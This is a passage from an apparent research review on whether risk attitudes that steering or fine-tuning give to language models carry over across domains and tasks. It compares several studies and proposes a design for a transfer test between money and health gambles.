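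The directions built from game instructions changed both choices and questionnaire answers, but this is weak evidence of a shared risk attitude. One instruction was to flip "as many cards as possible", which is about quantity as well as risk. After the researchers mathematically removed such cues from the directions, only 32 percent of the effect on choices remained, and it was no longer distinguishable from the effects of random directions. In both games and on DOSPERT, the bolder answer is the larger number, so a push towards larger numbers looks like boldness in all three.

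Fine-tuning might connect choices and self-reports more strongly than steering does. Kocielnik and colleagues cite work by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which models fine-tuned on risky choices could come to describe themselves as risk-seeking. The carry-over in that work is from choices to self-description, rather than from choices in one domain to choices in another.

### A separate direction for each domain

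In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a steering direction for each of 20 kinds of behaviour, including the five DOSPERT domains. They had models choose between two sensible actions in written scenarios, rather than asking for ratings. They built the directions from pairs of invented rationales, each explaining the appeal of one action, and tested them on new scenarios in seven open models.

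These directions kept most of their effect when the model's role changed. Liu and colleagues built them from scenarios in which the model decides for itself, then also applied them when it gave advice or carried out a task. When the model decided for itself, steering towards one action instead of the other changed how often it chose that action by 80 percentage points. The change was 72 points for everyday advice, 74 for advice about tasks and 67 for doing the tasks, or 85 to 93 percent of the original effect. These figures are averages over all 20 behaviours, which include organisation and modesty as well as risk, so the figures for risk alone could be higher or lower.

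The main experiments measure each direction's effect only on its own kind of behaviour, so they don't show whether the financial direction also affects health choices. The researchers would have obtained five directions even if a single attitude lay behind them all, so having five doesn't show that the models have five separate attitudes. Applying every risk direction in every risk domain would answer the question, giving 25 effects, five within a domain and 20 between domains. If the financial direction moved financial choices by 80 points and health choices by 60, the models' attitudes to financial and health risk would have a lot in common.

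The reason for a choice can also affect whether a risk attitude carries over. Liu and colleagues built a second set of directions from the models' final answers instead of the rationales. These could lead to the same choice for a different reason. For recreational risks, they could produce a romantic view of danger instead of the intended acceptance of a calculated risk. A taste for danger might carry over to motorcycling but not to decisions about a pension, so two directions that look equally effective in one domain could have quite different effects in another.

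### What a transfer test must hold out

The table shows how far each study moved from the task on which it trained or steered its models.

| Study | Source of the attitude | Test | Measure | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Foster | Portfolio choices | New portfolios, same format | Choice | Nearly all |
| Wang and colleagues | Two-option money lotteries | Four-option money lotteries | Choice | 80% match with the target, down from 91% |
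| Wang and colleagues | Two-option money lotteries | Five DOSPERT domains | Questionnaire | Most in finance, less elsewhere |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Described person | Simple and complex economic tasks | Decisions | Worse fit in complex tasks |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Choices in one game | The other game | Choice | 7% of the effect |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | First-person scenarios | Advice and task scenarios, same behaviour | Choice | 85–93% of the effect |

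None of these results shows that training a model on money gambles changes its choices about health or recreation. The only test of transfer from money to other domains used a questionnaire, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that questionnaire answers and choices can change separately.

A better test would train two versions of one model, a bold one and a cautious one, on the same money gambles. Comparing them with each other instead of with the original cancels out side effects that both share, such as a loss of general ability. The tester then measures each version's normalised certainty equivalent *u* in both domains and calculates

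transfer = (u_bold − u_cautious in the test domain) / (u_bold − u_cautious in the training domain)

Suppose the versions score 0.60 and 0.30 on money gambles, a gap of 0.30. For health, the tester could offer a patient either a guaranteed reduction of some number of days of illness or an even chance of 10 fewer days or no change. If the versions score 0.48 and 0.42 on the health gambles, the gap is 0.06, so the transfer is 0.06 / 0.30, or 20 percent. The tester doesn't need to know how much a day of health is worth in dollars, because both versions face the same options.

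Before a high figure can support a general attitude, the test must leave out everything else that the training could have taught:

- **The domain and its units.** The test shouldn't mention money, investing or winning. It should also drop any standing instruction from training, such as the line in Wang and colleagues' prompts that calls the model an economic agent.
- **The numbers.** New amounts and odds prevent the model from repeating answers it has learned.
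- **The answer format.** The bold option should come first as often as second. In some questions the bolder answer should be the smaller number, such as the minimum number of safety checks before a climb.
- **The shortcut of expected value.** A model trained to be risk-neutral may just learn to calculate averages, which works in any domain with numbers. The training targets should therefore be clearly risk-averse and clearly risk-seeking.

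If a test changes the numbers, the wording and the domain all at once, a failure is hard to interpret, so the tester should change them in stages. If the two versions of the model still choose differently with new numbers but stop doing so when the wording changes, the training was tied to the wording, and a test on health would add nothing. At each stage, the tester should also check that both versions still reject plainly worse options, since a model that no longer understands the question can look as if it has lost its trained attitude.

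Testing one new domain isn't enough to establish a general risk attitude. Money and health gambles with stated odds can prompt a model to calculate, while a choice about a mountain route may not, so the test should include both kinds of decision. The tester should also reverse the experiment by training on health and testing on money. If the attitude carries over only from money to health, the model may be treating every gamble with numbers as a financial question.
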